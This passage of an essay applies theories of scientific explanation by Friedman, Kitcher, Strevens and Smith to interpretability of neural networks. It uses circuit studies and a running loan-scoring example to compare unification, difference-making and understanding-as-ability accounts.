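Finding different circuits for the same task may sometimes be harmless. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. They used common words to extract some circuits and rare words to extract others. The circuits had different connections, but each worked well on the other words too. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared gave at least 99 per cent of the performance. When the team trained small networks to use two different rules, the method found circuits that worked differently, so it can detect a real difference.

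This suggests that researchers can disagree about the wiring while agreeing about the procedure. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits also change with seven reasonable choices in the analysis, and that the resulting circuits are not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) covers language models from three families and reports that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

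Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if all of them help people predict or control the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that passes the tests, rather than an arbitrary one, and running the same analysis on networks with random weights. Twenty such networks are enough for a test at the usual 5 per cent level, and the comparison would have exposed the perfect match between an algorithm and an untrained Pythia model. Someone who believes that a network has one true algorithm has just as much reason to follow this advice, because only evidence that excludes the alternatives can identify that algorithm.

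That evidence is hard to get. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that one example proves that a small circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, but proving that no smaller one would do requires ruling out every smaller circuit. Similarly, an auditor can prove that a bank's program uses the postcode by finding one applicant whose decision changes with it. To show that the postcode never affects a decision, a clerk could check all 264 possible applications to the loan scorer, but nobody could check every text that an applicant might send to a language model.

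## The unification standard: covering many cases with few patterns

When several explanations of a network pass the same causal tests, a natural reason to prefer one is that it accounts for more cases with fewer patterns. Some philosophers go further and hold the unification approach, the view that explaining consists of accounting for many cases with few patterns.

### Fewer facts to take for granted

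Scientists often explain one puzzling thing by another that nobody can explain. Water turns to steam because heat makes its molecules move fast enough to overcome the forces between them, but we can then ask why molecules obey the laws of mechanics. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, asked how replacing one puzzle with another could improve our understanding. Like Hempel and Oppenheim, he didn't think familiarity was the answer, since most people are familiar with refrigerators without understanding them.

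Friedman's answer was that scientists replace many puzzles with a few. Gases obey the Boyle–Charles law, which relates their pressure, volume and temperature. They also obey Graham's law on how fast they diffuse, and each gas takes a particular amount of heat to warm up. Physicists once had to accept these as three separate facts. The kinetic theory derives all three from the assumption that gases consist of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. The same laws also account for the orbits of planets and the fall of a stone. If the theory had explained only the Boyle–Charles law, he thought, it would have replaced one brute fact with another and added nothing to our understanding.

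Counting the facts is hard because we can join four laws with "and" and call the result one law, or split one law, S, into a consequence, P, and the statement "if P, then S". Friedman therefore counted only statements that scientists could accept on independent grounds. The only reason to believe "if P, then S" may be that S is true, so splitting S this way doesn't make it two laws. Four laws with separate evidence still count as four when joined. On his definition, a law explains its consequences if it reduces the number of independent laws we have to accept.

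Kitcher, in *Explanation, conjunction, and unification* (1976), objected that many good explanations need several laws at once. For example, physicists explain why a gas cools when it expands in an insulated container by using both the Boyle–Charles law and the conservation of energy. Neither law gives the result alone. But because physicists have separate evidence for each, the pair still counts as two laws and doesn't reduce the number we have to accept, so Friedman's definition wrongly implies that the pair doesn't explain the cooling. One could amend the definition to allow such cases, but it would still depend on the idea of independent grounds for accepting a law, and Friedman admitted he could say little to clarify that idea.

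### Counting patterns instead of laws

In *Explanatory Unification* (1981) and, more fully, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), Kitcher counted ways of deriving things instead of laws. He noted that students can recite Newton's laws and still fail the exercises at the end of the chapter. What they haven't learned, on his view, is the theory's *argument patterns*, which are forms of derivation with blanks. A pattern has three parts:

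- *Schematic sentences* have letters in place of some of their words, as in "Organisms with two copies of A develop P".
- *Filling instructions* state what may replace each letter. Here A must be a variant of a gene and P a trait, so one result is "Organisms with two copies of the sickling variant develop sickle-cell anaemia".
- A *classification* states which sentences are premises, which ones follow from others, and by what rules.

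Kitcher's best example is genetics. Mendel's pattern assigns gene variants to the members of a family tree, gives each of a parent's two variants a one-half chance of passing to any child, and derives the expected traits. If each parent carries one dominant and one recessive variant, a quarter of their offspring should show the recessive trait. Geneticists later found that genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together, and that some variants are passed on more than half the time. They replaced Mendel's fixed rules with blanks that are filled in differently for different genes. Genetics then explained more cases but contained fewer general laws about how genes pass from parent to child.

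The best set of patterns derives the most conclusions from the fewest and most *stringent* patterns. A stringent pattern tightly limits what can fill its blanks, unlike "P, therefore P", which fits any fact. A derivation explains its conclusion if it uses a pattern from this set. Kitcher gave no formula for weighing the three considerations, but thought they were enough to settle the cases that had troubled earlier theories. He also required people to use their patterns consistently, so someone who accepts a pattern as explaining the orbit of Mars can't reject it for Venus.

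### One pattern for 264 decisions

For the loan scorer, a single pattern is enough:

1. Applicant a has inputs I, M, P and A.
2. An applicant's score is 3I − 4M + 2P + A.
3. Applicant a's score is S.
4. The program approves scores of 10 or more and refuses the rest.
5. The program's decision on a is D.

The filling instructions are to take the inputs from a's form, replace S with a number, and replace D with "approve" or "refuse". Sentences 1, 2 and 4 are premises, sentence 3 follows from 1 and 2 by arithmetic, and sentence 5 follows from 3 and 4. This pattern derives all 264 possible decisions, 108 of which are approvals.

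Suppose the bank instead writes a separate letter to each applicant. The letter to our applicant, who earns 40,000, gives one missed payment as the reason for the refusal. Under Kitcher's consistency rule, that reason should lead to a refusal for everyone with one missed payment. But an otherwise identical applicant who earns 50,000 scores 11 and gets the loan. The bank has to add income to its letter, then postcode and age, until it has either given the whole formula or described a single applicant. Each short letter may correctly state what would have changed one decision, but the 264 letters together needn't provide any general rule. A bank that treated similar people differently could still write each of them a plausible letter.

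But counting patterns has a loophole. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers 2011), a thesis that includes a revised 2007 article, showed that we can replace any set of patterns with one in which every fact explains itself. For the loan scorer, the new pattern would be "The program's decision on a is D, therefore the program's decision on a is D", with instructions to use only decisions that the formula gives. It derives the same 264 conclusions and is at least as stringent. Kitcher had tried to prevent such tricks by excluding any pattern that could derive every sentence if its filling instructions were relaxed. His rule doesn't exclude this pattern, because its conclusions are always about the program's decisions.

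The philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert avoid this loophole by returning to counting facts. On their theory, a derivation unifies our knowledge if it lets us derive facts we previously had to take as given, but every new hypothesis carries a penalty. The formula's gain over 264 decisions easily outweighs its penalty, while repeating a decision gains nothing. If there is only one decision to explain, the penalty for a new hypothesis is larger than the gain.

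### Shadows and missed payments

Bromberger's flagpole was a problem for Hempel because one can deduce the pole's height from its shadow, yet the shadow doesn't explain the height. Kitcher answered that we already explain the sizes of flagpoles, mountains and stars with one pattern, which traces how a thing originated and what has happened to it since. Adding a pattern that derives heights from shadows would be unnecessary, and it couldn't replace the first pattern because objects in the dark have no shadows. Kitcher also rejected the reply that an unlit tower still has a disposition to cast a shadow. He refused to count the dispositions this reply needs as one property, because they are too different. A window pane would have to be disposed to cast a shadow if someone painted it, and an embryo's gut if someone unrolled it.

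He dealt with irrelevant facts in a similar way. If a magician casts a spell on some salt and it then dissolves in water, we could derive this from the "law" that all enchanted salt dissolves. But chemistry already has a pattern that covers salt with and without a spell, so the law about enchanted salt would add a pattern without adding any conclusions.

The clerk who worked backwards from a score to the missed payments also used a single pattern, and it too has 264 conclusions. Kitcher could reply that we already explain missed payments by illness and lost jobs, so the backward pattern is unnecessary. Gijsbers objects that this kind of reply assumes we know the history. If nobody knows how a flagpole came to be its present height, deriving the height from the shadow adds a new conclusion, and so does deriving a missed payment from the score if nobody knows why the applicant missed it.

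A deeper problem is that, even if we know everything, counting patterns gives no reason to prefer explaining the present by the past over explaining the past by the present. The basic laws of physics work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so someone who can derive a pole's present state from its past can, in principle, also derive its past from its present, using a pattern that is just as general. Eric Barnes, in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* (1992), also concluded that Kitcher's theory can't account for the direction of explanation. Schurz and Lambert get the direction right by giving extra credit to derivations that run from cause to effect, but this assumes causation, which Kitcher wanted to derive from unification.

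The philosopher David Lewis asked what happens if the world isn't unified. If its causes are miscellaneous, the neatest system might leave some out. Kitcher replied that there are no facts about causes apart from our search for order, and that the correct explanations are the ones science would settle on if it continued indefinitely and rationally.

Machines make that reply harder to accept, because people can deliberately build untidy ones. When the bank swapped its formula for a look-up table, the formula was still the neatest account of the decisions, but it no longer produced them. Kitcher's best answer would be that an explanation must also unify other facts, such as what the computer's memory contains and what happens when a clerk edits one row of the table. The formula accounts for neither of these. Collecting such facts about a trained network, though, takes experiments.

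### Bald club members and a falling colleague

Gijsbers imagines that a tornado destroys a town and only a list of its residents survives, showing which clubs each one belonged to and whether they were bald. Every member of the local Rotary club was bald. We can derive many facts from this one premise, but it doesn't explain why any member was bald, because joining the club didn't cause baldness.

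Gijsbers also argues that explanation is possible without unification. Schurz had described looking out of a third-floor window and seeing a colleague, Peter, fall past. Hearing that the fire brigade is testing a jumping sheet helps explain the fall, while hearing that Peter passed the fifth floor a second earlier doesn't. Schurz's reason was that the test needs less explanation than the fall. Gijsbers replied that if the test makes the fall practically certain, the fall must be at least about as probable as the test. But Schurz meant that we can easily imagine how a test might come about, not that it is more probable. Gijsbers answered that we can then imagine how the fall might come about in the same way. So one surprising fact can explain another without making our picture of the world more unified.

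In a similar case, a memory fault changes one applicant's score from 12 to 8, and the applicant is refused. Kitcher could include the fault in a general pattern for hardware faults. But an engineer who finds the fault has explained the refusal, and would have explained it even if no other computer had ever failed.

Another objection is that, under this standard, only the best system explains anything. As Valentino and Freitas describe Kitcher's view, Einstein's theory covers more than Newton's, so only Einstein's validly explains the planets' orbits. Kitcher accepted that people still explain orbits with Newton's theory, and treated his strict requirement as an idealisation. He also allowed an everyday answer to be a fragment of a derivation in the best system, so "You missed a payment" can help explain the refusal because it is part of the derivation from the formula. With a large network,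 nobody has the full derivation in a usable form, so it is hard to tell whether a short answer is a fragment of it.

### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) applies the idea of getting more from less to what a person has in mind. On his account, one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. He recalls a fellow student who memorised a long proof in logic for an exam. The student would have been lost if he had forgotten one step, whereas a logician remembers a few main ideas and works out the rest.

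Wilkenfeld measures compression by *minimum description length*, which adds the length of a rule to the length of whatever we still have to specify once we know the rule. Take the 264 loan decisions. A plain list needs one bit (a single yes or no) for each, or 264 bits. The rule "approve incomes of 60,000 or more" is right about 216 of them, but even the most efficient code needs about 180 bits to pick out the 48 exceptions. The formula has no exceptions, and we can write its five numbers in five bits each, or 25 bits in all. (This leaves out the few bits needed to say what kind of rule each one is.)

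Compression also guards against mistaking noise for a pattern. A complicated curve can pass through every point in a set of measurements, errors included, and then predict the next measurement badly. A simpler curve that fits the points less exactly usually predicts it better.

Unlike Kitcher, Wilkenfeld doesn't require an explanation to be an argument, and he counts only compression that people can use. For example, logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" from a single symbol that means "not both". The resulting system has fewer basic elements but is harder to follow, so most people understand logic less well through it. He also says that someone who only knows which button starts a program doesn't understand much of what the program predicts. By this standard, a bank employee doesn't understand a network's decisions just because they can run it on any application.

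### Grading the methods of interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply ideas like these to mechanistic interpretability, the search for causal explanations of what happens inside neural networks. They collect the qualities that several philosophical traditions value in an explanation, call them explanatory virtues, and grade four methods on each. Their grades for simplicity and unification are:

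| Method | What it provides | Simplicity | Unification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Groups of similar inputs, each represented by a typical one | Moderate | Poor |
| Sparse autoencoders | A few active "features" that stand for a layer's values | Good | Poor |
| Circuits | The parts of the network that carry out one task | Moderate | Poor |
| Compact proofs | A guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy | Good | Poor |

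How well sparse autoencoders meet the unification standard depends on how we measure simplicity. They have a long list of features and describe each input by the few that are active. If we count only active features, the best list would have a separate feature for each of the 264 loan applications, because every application would then need just one. Description length removes that list's advantage by also counting the roughly eight bits needed to identify the active feature.

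Compact proofs test explanations that other methods produce. A good explanation should make it quicker to prove that a network performs well. Suppose a network is meant to make the same decisions as the loan formula. Without an explanation, an auditor has to run all 264 applications. If the auditor has proved that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, they only have to check two incomes for each of the 24 combinations of the other inputs, the lowest that the formula approves and the one just below it, which takes 48 runs. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

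Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate circuits poorly on unification because researchers usually study one task at a time and don't favour explanations that share parts. There are exceptions, such as *induction heads*, which help a language model continue a sequence it has seen before and contribute to many different tasks. The full trace of a network's calculations is accurate but also does badly on unification, because it treats every input separately.

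Their mathematical definition of unification is less convincing than their grades. It compares the probability that an explanation gives to all the data together with the product of the probabilities it gives to each item alone:

unification = average of log [P(all items) / (P(item 1) × P(item 2) × …)].

Suppose a bank either refuses everyone with a missed payment or ignores missed payments and approves everyone, and each policy is equally likely. Any one applicant with a missed payment has a 1/2 chance of refusal. The chance that two such applicants are both refused is also 1/2, rather than the 1/4 it would be if the decisions were independent. The ratio of these two probabilities is 2, which is one bit of unification. The loan formula, however, gives every decision a probability of 1, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. A formula that derives 264 decisions therefore scores no better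 than a table that lists them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's written grading criteria are closer to Kitcher's idea, since they cover whether a method favours one account over a collection of separate ones.

They also warn against too much unification. A conspiracy theory may connect hundreds of odd facts through one hidden plot, but they blame its failure mainly on complexity, because its believers have to keep adding details to explain away the evidence against it.

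### A short rule about tenants

An explanation can be simple and unifying and still get the causes wrong. In the earlier bank example, every tenant earns 40,000 and every homeowner earns 60,000. The rule "refuse tenants and approve homeowners" matches every decision and is shorter than the formula, so it compresses these decisions better, even though the program never uses tenancy.

We can test the rule by submitting each of the 264 possible applications twice, once for a tenant and once for a homeowner. The program makes the same decision both times, but the rule gives opposite answers, so it is right in half the cases (264 out of 528), as we would expect from a coin toss.

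Once these results are among the facts to unify, the formula unifies them much better than the tenancy rule does. A defender of unification can fairly say that the standard failed only because it was applied to too few facts. But the missing facts came from an intervention on tenancy, which nothing in the bank's records would have prompted anyone to try. Wilkenfeld accepts that causal information is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding in general, so on his view the tenancy rule could give real understanding of the bank's past decisions, though it wouldn't help a tenant who has just had a pay rise decide whether to apply.

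Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid the problem by requiring an explanation to be causal before they compare its other virtues. The tenancy rule fails that requirement, however short it is. Many surrogate models don't have to pass such a test. A bank that chose a surrogate because it was short and matched the bank's past decisions could easily end up with the tenancy rule.

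## Strevens's account: causes selected for making a difference

The rule "refuse tenants" summarises a bank's decisions without mentioning anything that caused them. Theories that require only causes include too much, because nearly everything nearby has some effect. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) imagines that assassins poison a sultan's wine while a very heavy courtier is nearby. The courtier's gravity pulls slightly on the molecules of the poison, so without him the sultan would have died in a minutely different way. But his gravity doesn't belong in an explanation of the death, just as heat from a neighbouring computer doesn't belong in an explanation of a loan refusal, even though it affects how charge moves through the chip that computed the decision.

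In a 2004 paper, Strevens proposed a way to leave such facts out, and he developed it in his book *Depth* (2008). He starts with the causes that physics recognises, then uses the unification approach's preference for generality to decide which of them to keep. He calls this the *kairetic* account, from the Greek *kairos*, a decisive point. In an essay summarising the book, also titled *Depth*, Strevens (2011) describes the aim as finding the least detailed causal story that still makes the event certain, or at least very likely.

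### Dropping and loosening premises

The procedure has three steps:

1. Write down true premises that together entail the event, in a derivation that follows the causal process.
2. Remove each premise, or make it less specific, as far as possible without losing the entailment.
3. Keep what is left. These are the *difference-makers*.

Removing a premise from an explanation leaves open whether it is true, rather than denying it. Suppose we are explaining why a thrown cannonball broke a jar. If we remove the premise about gravity, gravity could have any strength, and the ball might have crashed to the ground before reaching the jar. The other premises no longer entail that the jar broke, so the premise about gravity has to stay. The premise about the ball's weight has to stay too, but it can be less precise. If the ball weighed exactly 2 kilograms, we need only say that it weighed between 1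 and 10 kilograms.

Which causes we can remove depends on how we describe the event. The courtier's gravity affects the exact paths of the molecules, but not whether the sultan died. Similarly, all four inputs make a difference to a loan score of exactly 8, but some may make no difference to the refusal.

The derivation has to follow the causal process, because otherwise a mere correlation could count as an explanation. Strevens imagines two horns, one on each side of the Bosphorus, that always sound at the same moment and call the soldiers on their own side to assemble. We can infer from the sound of the European horn that the soldiers on the Asian side assembled, but it doesn't explain why they did, because they couldn't hear it. The rule about tenants fails for the same reason, since the program never reads whether an applicant is a tenant.

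This requirement also rules out a logical trick. Suppose the refused applicant's name begins with K. We could replace the premise that the applicant missed a payment with two others: that the name begins with K, and that either the name doesn't begin with K or the applicant missed a payment. Together these entail the missed payment, so the refusal still follows, and now it seems to depend on the name. But no step in the program corresponds to that inference, so the derivation isn't causal.

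### What is left of the loan refusal

For the refused applicant, the premises are the four inputs (I = 4, M = 1, P = 0 and A = 0), the formula, the cut-off and the fact that the computer ran the program correctly. Here is what happens to each input:

- **Age** drops out. Without it, the score could be 8 or 9, and the program refuses both.
- **Postcode** stays. Without it, the score could reach 10.
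- **Missed payments** stay, but "exactly one" loosens to "at least one".
- **Income** loosens too. The premises now have to entail a refusal even for someone over 40, so 3I − 4 + 1 must be less than 10. Any income below about 43,300 will do.

So the program refused the loan because the applicant earned less than about 43,300, had missed at least one payment and lived outside the favoured postcodes. The applicant's postcode and age both added zero to the score, but the explanation includes only the postcode.

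We would have got a different answer by loosening the income first. While the age premise is still there, 3I − 4 only has to be less than 10, so the limit on income rises to about 46,700. We then can't remove the age premise, because someone over 40 who earned 46,000 would get the loan. The applicant was two points short of the cut-off. We can use one of those points to cover both age groups, or use both to widen the range of incomes.

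On Strevens's account, as Potochnik sets it out in *Explanation and Understanding*, a factor counts as a difference-maker if it appears in any version that the procedure ends with. If both versions are equally good, the applicant's age made a difference, even though being over 40 wouldn't have got this applicant the loan.

### Breaking the tie

Generality might settle it. *Depth*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes generality as the range of possible systems for which an explanation would be true. *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability* (Imbert 2013) proposes a similar measure of depth, the range of circumstances that an explanation identifies as leaving the outcome unchanged. If we count every income and both age groups equally, the explanation without age covers nearly twice as many cases, because it applies to everyone who earns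 less than 43,300, not just one age group.

But the result can change if we count only applicants with at least one missed payment and no favoured postcode. Suppose that 5 per cent of them are over 40 and that, in each age group, 40 per cent earn less than 43,300 and 50 per cent earn less than 46,700. The explanation without age then covers 40 per cent of these applicants, while the one with age covers half of the 95 per cent who are not over 40, or 47.5 per cent.

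Strevens could object to counting actual applicants. AcaWiki's *The Causal and Unification Accounts of Explanation Unified*, a summary of his 2004 paper, notes that his account concerns possible systems and, unlike the unification approach, doesn't require simplicity. But considering possible applicants leaves open how much weight each should get. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that his book offers "hints of measures, but no measures" of generality and the other qualities it weighs.

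We could add a rule to remove whole premises before loosening any. That would remove age here, but it wouldn't settle every case. An applicant with an income of 50,000, two missed payments and no extra points scores 7. We can remove either the postcode or the age from the explanation of this refusal, but not both, because together they could add three points.

We also can't just take the most general premise. "The score was below 10" covers all 156 refusals among the 264 possible applications, but the applicant learns almost nothing from it. Strevens allows us to extend an explanation back along the chain of causes, so we can ask why the score was below 10, but then we face the same tie again.

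Trained networks probably produce many such ties. In the tiny network whose three units a, b and c each hold a copy of x, the output is a − b + c. The output must be x if a equals x and b equals c, whatever value b and c share. It must also be x if c equals x and a equals b. The procedure gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

### Keeping unrelated causes apart

We can also loosen a premise too much. If a rock broke a window, then either a rock or a sonic boom broke it, and this premise is more general than the one about the rock. Similarly, we could explain the loan refusal by the applicant's details "or a memory fault that lowered the score". Nothing so far prevents us from adding more alternatives.

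Strevens therefore requires *cohesion*, which means that the different ways the premises could be true must be neighbouring versions of one causal process. Throws of slightly heavier and lighter rocks are neighbours, but a thrown rock and a sonic boom are not.

Strevens relies on fundamental physics to determine which processes are neighbours, but critics doubt that physics can do this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts wings of different materials and flexibility as neighbours. But if Billy's rock breaks a bottle just before Suzy's arrives, Strevens has to deny that the two throws are neighbours, however similar they are, because otherwise Suzy's would count as a cause.

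Physical similarity also seems an odd test to apply to software. Two makes of chip may run the loan formula through quite different physical processes, while the formula and a look-up table on the same chip may be physically more alike. But an explanation of the refusal should group the two chips together and distinguish the formula from the table.

Strevens answers by putting some facts into a *framework*, which means taking them for granted. For example, we can assume the computer carries out its program and explain the refusal from there. He treats the Lotka–Volterra equations for populations of predators and prey this way, since they apply to many physically different kinds of predator. But he ranks such explanations below those that also explain what the framework assumes.

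Potochnik sees no good reason for that ranking. Biologists constantly use terms such as "fitness" and "camouflage", which cover physically very different things, and they seldom try to eliminate them. She seems right about the loan at least. If the chip worked, details about it would not help the applicant understand why the loan was refused.

Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, suggests judging cohesion by how well a way of grouping processes organises our causal knowledge. He compares this to a sequence that begins 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 5. It looks baffling until it is written in rows of four, so that the columns are the odd numbers, the powers of two, the Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the previous two) and the primes. By this standard, runs of the same program on different chips could belong together, because grouping them helps people organise what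 they know about computers. Unification would then help determine which processes are alike, as well as how general an explanation should be.

### Events that would have happened anyway

Suppose a clerk has orders to refuse our applicant if the program doesn't. Even with a clean payment record, the applicant wouldn't have got the loan, so a simple what-if test implies that the missed payment made no difference. Strevens's procedure avoids this mistake because it requires only one set of true premises from which we can't remove the missed payment, and that set doesn't have to mention the clerk. We also can't explain the refusal by the clerk's decision, because the clerk never made one.

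Hall argues that Strevens's definitions don't reliably exclude backups. In his example, neuron C makes neuron E fire by way of D. Neuron A fires at the same time and would have made E fire by way of B, but C blocks B. Given the wiring, A's firing entails that E fires, whether or not C does. If we remove A, the entailment fails, so A looks like a difference-maker.

In 2007, Strevens answered a similar objection by requiring the premises to identify something that plays a causal role in every situation where they are true. But Hall adds that A's firing affects the colour in which E fires, so A has some causal influence on E either way. Strevens's requirement may therefore not exclude it.

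In other cases, two causes both operate, and each would have been enough alone. Two men throw scimitars at an intruder, and both blades pierce his heart at the same moment. Strevens argues that once we loosen the description of one throw, it fits the other equally well. The final explanation includes a throw but doesn't specify which, and he thinks this matches our uncertainty about what to call the cause.

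That also seems right for two copies of the loan program that both refuse an applicant when one refusal is enough. But if one program refused because of the missed payment and a different program refused because of the postcode, the loosened descriptions would still differ. The applicant would need to hear both reasons, since fixing either problem alone wouldn't get them the loan.

### Explanations without causes

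Strevens holds that all explanations depend on causal information, even equilibrium explanations, which seem to be an exception. For example, an economist may explain the state of a market by showing that it would have ended up there from any starting point, without describing the path it took. Strevens argues that this explanation is still causal, and that it omits the path because the path made no difference.

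Similarly, if a bank fits a formula with a few multipliers by minimising the squared error, there is usually one best set of multipliers, and training in small enough steps will reach it from any starting values, so an explanation of the multipliers can leave the starting values out. A neural network usually ends up with different weights if it starts from different ones, so an explanation of its weights has to include the starting values.

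It is harder to give a causal account of why no useful loan program can meet three definitions of fairness when two groups repay at different rates. We could start with the causes of a particular bank's failure to build such a program, then drop every fact that the failure doesn't depend on. This would remove the facts about the engineers and computers, leaving the repayment rates and some algebra.

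The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same issue about physicists' explanations of why magnets and fluids behave alike near certain critical points. It suggests that Strevens may count these explanations as causal because the procedure that produced them began with causes. This would preserve his claim that all explanations are causal, but only by weakening what "causal" means.

### False assumptions that mark what doesn't matter

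Scientists often assume something false about an unimportant factor instead of just leaving it out. For example, to explain why a gas's pressure rises as its volume shrinks (Boyle's law), they usually treat its molecules as infinitely small, so that they never collide. Strevens thinks this is harmless because collisions make no difference to whether a gas obeys the law. The assumption can also be informative, because physicists know it is false and can see from its use that collisions don't matter here.

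A bank could do the same by writing to the refused applicant, "Suppose you were over 40. Your score would be 9, and we would still refuse the loan." The assumption is false, but it shows that age made no difference. The bank couldn't do this with the postcode, because it would approve the loan if the applicant had a favoured one.

Strevens also lets an explanation omit small difference-makers for the sake of generality. The other planets slightly affect Mars's exact orbit, but he would leave them out and claims they add nothing to our understanding of it. Potochnik objects that the pull of the other planets is sometimes precisely what someone wants to understand.

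### Simplified explanations of AI decisions

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses idealisation to defend methods such as LIME, which explain a complex model with a simpler one. Critics call these explanations rationalisations, because the simple model works differently from the original and sometimes gives different outputs. Fleisher accepts both facts but argues that the ideal gas law also misdescribes how gases work and makes poor predictions outside a certain range, and students who learn it still understand gases better.

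He argues that LIME's inaccuracies have the same benefits as good scientific idealisations. They make the model simple enough to follow, and they show what is unimportant, for instance by greying out parts of a picture. They also help people focus on one pattern by setting aside other real influences. To explain why vampire bats share food, biologists similarly imagine an infinite population that reproduces asexually.

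Strevens's account of idealisation permits false assumptions only about things that make no difference, so setting aside real influences goes further than it allows. LIME can break this rule by varying our applicant's income only slightly, which makes income appear not to matter even though a large enough rise would have secured the loan. Fleisher sees the focus on small changes as an advantage because applicants are more likely to be able to make them, but here it would hide the change the applicant needs.

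Using a falsehood to mark something as unimportant also works only if the reader recognises that it is false. A physicist knows that molecules collide, but an applicant who sees a zero next to "income" will probably think the program ignored their income.

As Fleisher reports, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, one of the critics, argued in 2019 that for many purposes a model people can read is about as accurate as a neural network. In those cases, people don't need to rely on an explanation that misdescribes the model. Fleisher agrees that this is a strong reason to use readable models where they are accurate enough, but adds that many developers find neural networks significantly better at tasks such as translation and recognising images.

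A simplified model can match nearly every decision and still hide what mattered. Suppose the bank explains its decisions with a formula that leaves out age:

score = 3I − 4M + 2P.

With the same cut-off, the simplified formula agrees with the real program on 260 of the 264 possible applications (98.5 per cent). The four errors concern people over 40 who got the loan with a score of exactly 10. The formula also misleads four people who are not over 40 and scored 9. It correctly predicts their refusals, but the extra point for age would have got them the loan. An auditor looking for age discrimination needs to see all eight cases, but the measure of agreement counts the second four as successes.

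On Strevens's account, a better test would be whether the simplification distorts anything that made a difference to the decision being explained. The formula without age passes for our original applicant but fails for those four people. But applying the test requires knowing the real difference-makers, and with a neural network, people use the simplified model to find them.

In reply to a similar worry, Fleisher argues that scientists studying bats or the climate also have to rely on imperfect models, which they judge by their predictions and other evidence. He concedes that current methods of explaining AI often disagree with each other, so many of their results may not yet deserve the same trust. A difference between the two cases also supports Rudin, because a bank can often replace its network with a formula that is easier to understand, and scientists can't do that with the climate.

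## Smith's account: understanding as the ability to form rational intentions

A refused applicant could have a correct list of difference-makers and still not know what to do about the refusal. Simon, Woodward, Kitcher and Strevens wrote mostly about what an explanation has to contain. In his 2014 paper, Smith asked what a person must be able to do with an explanation in order to understand why something happened.

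### Hempel's dilemma

Hempel thought a theory of explanation could ignore understanding. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2018), in *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, present his and Oppenheim's reasoning as a dilemma. If understanding is subjective, it is a feeling that something is familiar or makes sense. Everyone may lack that feeling about a correct explanation and have it about a false story, so it would be a mistake to require it. If understanding is objective, it is just what people have when they know the laws and facts that entail the event, so requiring an explanation to produce it would add nothing.

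There is good evidence that the feeling of understanding is unreliable. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) describes experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and his colleagues. People rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood various devices. Then they tried to explain in detail how the devices work, answered questions that experts consider central, and read an expert's explanation. After each step, they rated their original understanding again. The ratings dropped sharply, and many people were shocked by how little they had known. People were much better at judging how well they knew facts, procedures and stories.

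These experiments also suggest a way out of the dilemma. People discovered their mistake by trying to do something and failing. They had started out confident, so they didn't lack a feeling of understanding. Understanding also needn't be the same as having an explanation, because someone can read a correct explanation and still be unable to answer questions about it. Ylikoski, following Wittgenstein, concludes that understanding is an ability. Wilkenfeld (2014), in *Functional explaining*, suggests that philosophers took so long to consider such options because, for fifty years, their theories of explanation were far more sophisticated than their theories of understanding.

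### Two definitions

Smith thinks that the ability in question is the ability to form rational intentions. He distinguishes two kinds of understanding:

- *Understanding that X* requires forming a representation of X and being able to use it to form rational intentions across a range of conceivable conditions.
- *Understanding why X* requires having a representation of a successful explanation of X and being able to use that representation in the same way.

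On a natural reading, an intention is rational if it makes sense given the person's goals and other beliefs. For example, an applicant who understands that the bank refused the loan will look for another lender if they still need the money, and cancel their order for a new car if they can't pay for it. They can do both without knowing why the bank refused.

Understanding why also requires a successful explanation. The definition doesn't specify what makes an explanation successful, so we could combine it with Woodward's standard, Strevens's or even Hempel's. But it avoids the dilemma. A feeling of understanding isn't enough, because someone who has it may still make foolish plans. Possessing an explanation isn't enough either, because someone may not be able to use it.

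Smith returned to the subject in *The relationship between consciousness, understanding, and rationality* (2016), which discusses an "RC account" that connects understanding with representations and rational intentions in the same way. On this account, a person understands something better if they could form rational intentions for a wider range of goals and beliefs, and there is no sharp point at which understanding begins.

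### What to do about a score of 8

Suppose two applicants have the same details, with an income of 40,000, one missed payment, and no points for postcode or age. The bank tells one of them only that the score was 8. It gives the other the formula and the cut-off. Both want the loan, each new application costs a fee, and the bank accepts any income figure. Here is what the second applicant can work out:

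| What changes | New score | Sensible plan |
|---|---|---|
| A pay rise to 45,000 | 9.5 | Don't reapply yet |
| A job offer at 50,000 | 11 | Take the job, then reapply |
| A second missed payment | 4 | Try another lender |
| The bank deducts two points per missed payment instead of four | 10 | Reapply now |
| A job offer at 50,000, but the bank raises its cut-off to 12 | 11 | Don't reapply yet |

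The first applicant could only guess at these plans. They can tell a friend that the score was 8, so they may understand *that* it was 8, at least a little, but they hardly understand why the bank refused the loan.

The second applicant can also use the formula for other goals. If they give up on the loan and decide to campaign against scoring people by postcode, they can cite their own case as evidence, because a favoured postcode would have reversed the decision.

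Someone who had memorised all 264 decisions would know whether to take the job at 50,000 and reapply. But if the bank changed how much it deducts for a missed payment, they wouldn't know what to do, because a list of old decisions doesn't show how to work out new ones. Someone else might trust a friend who says, "Wait until you earn 50,000." Their plan to wait is rational, but they didn't use an explanation to form it, so it doesn't show that they understand why the bank refused.

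### Things nobody can change

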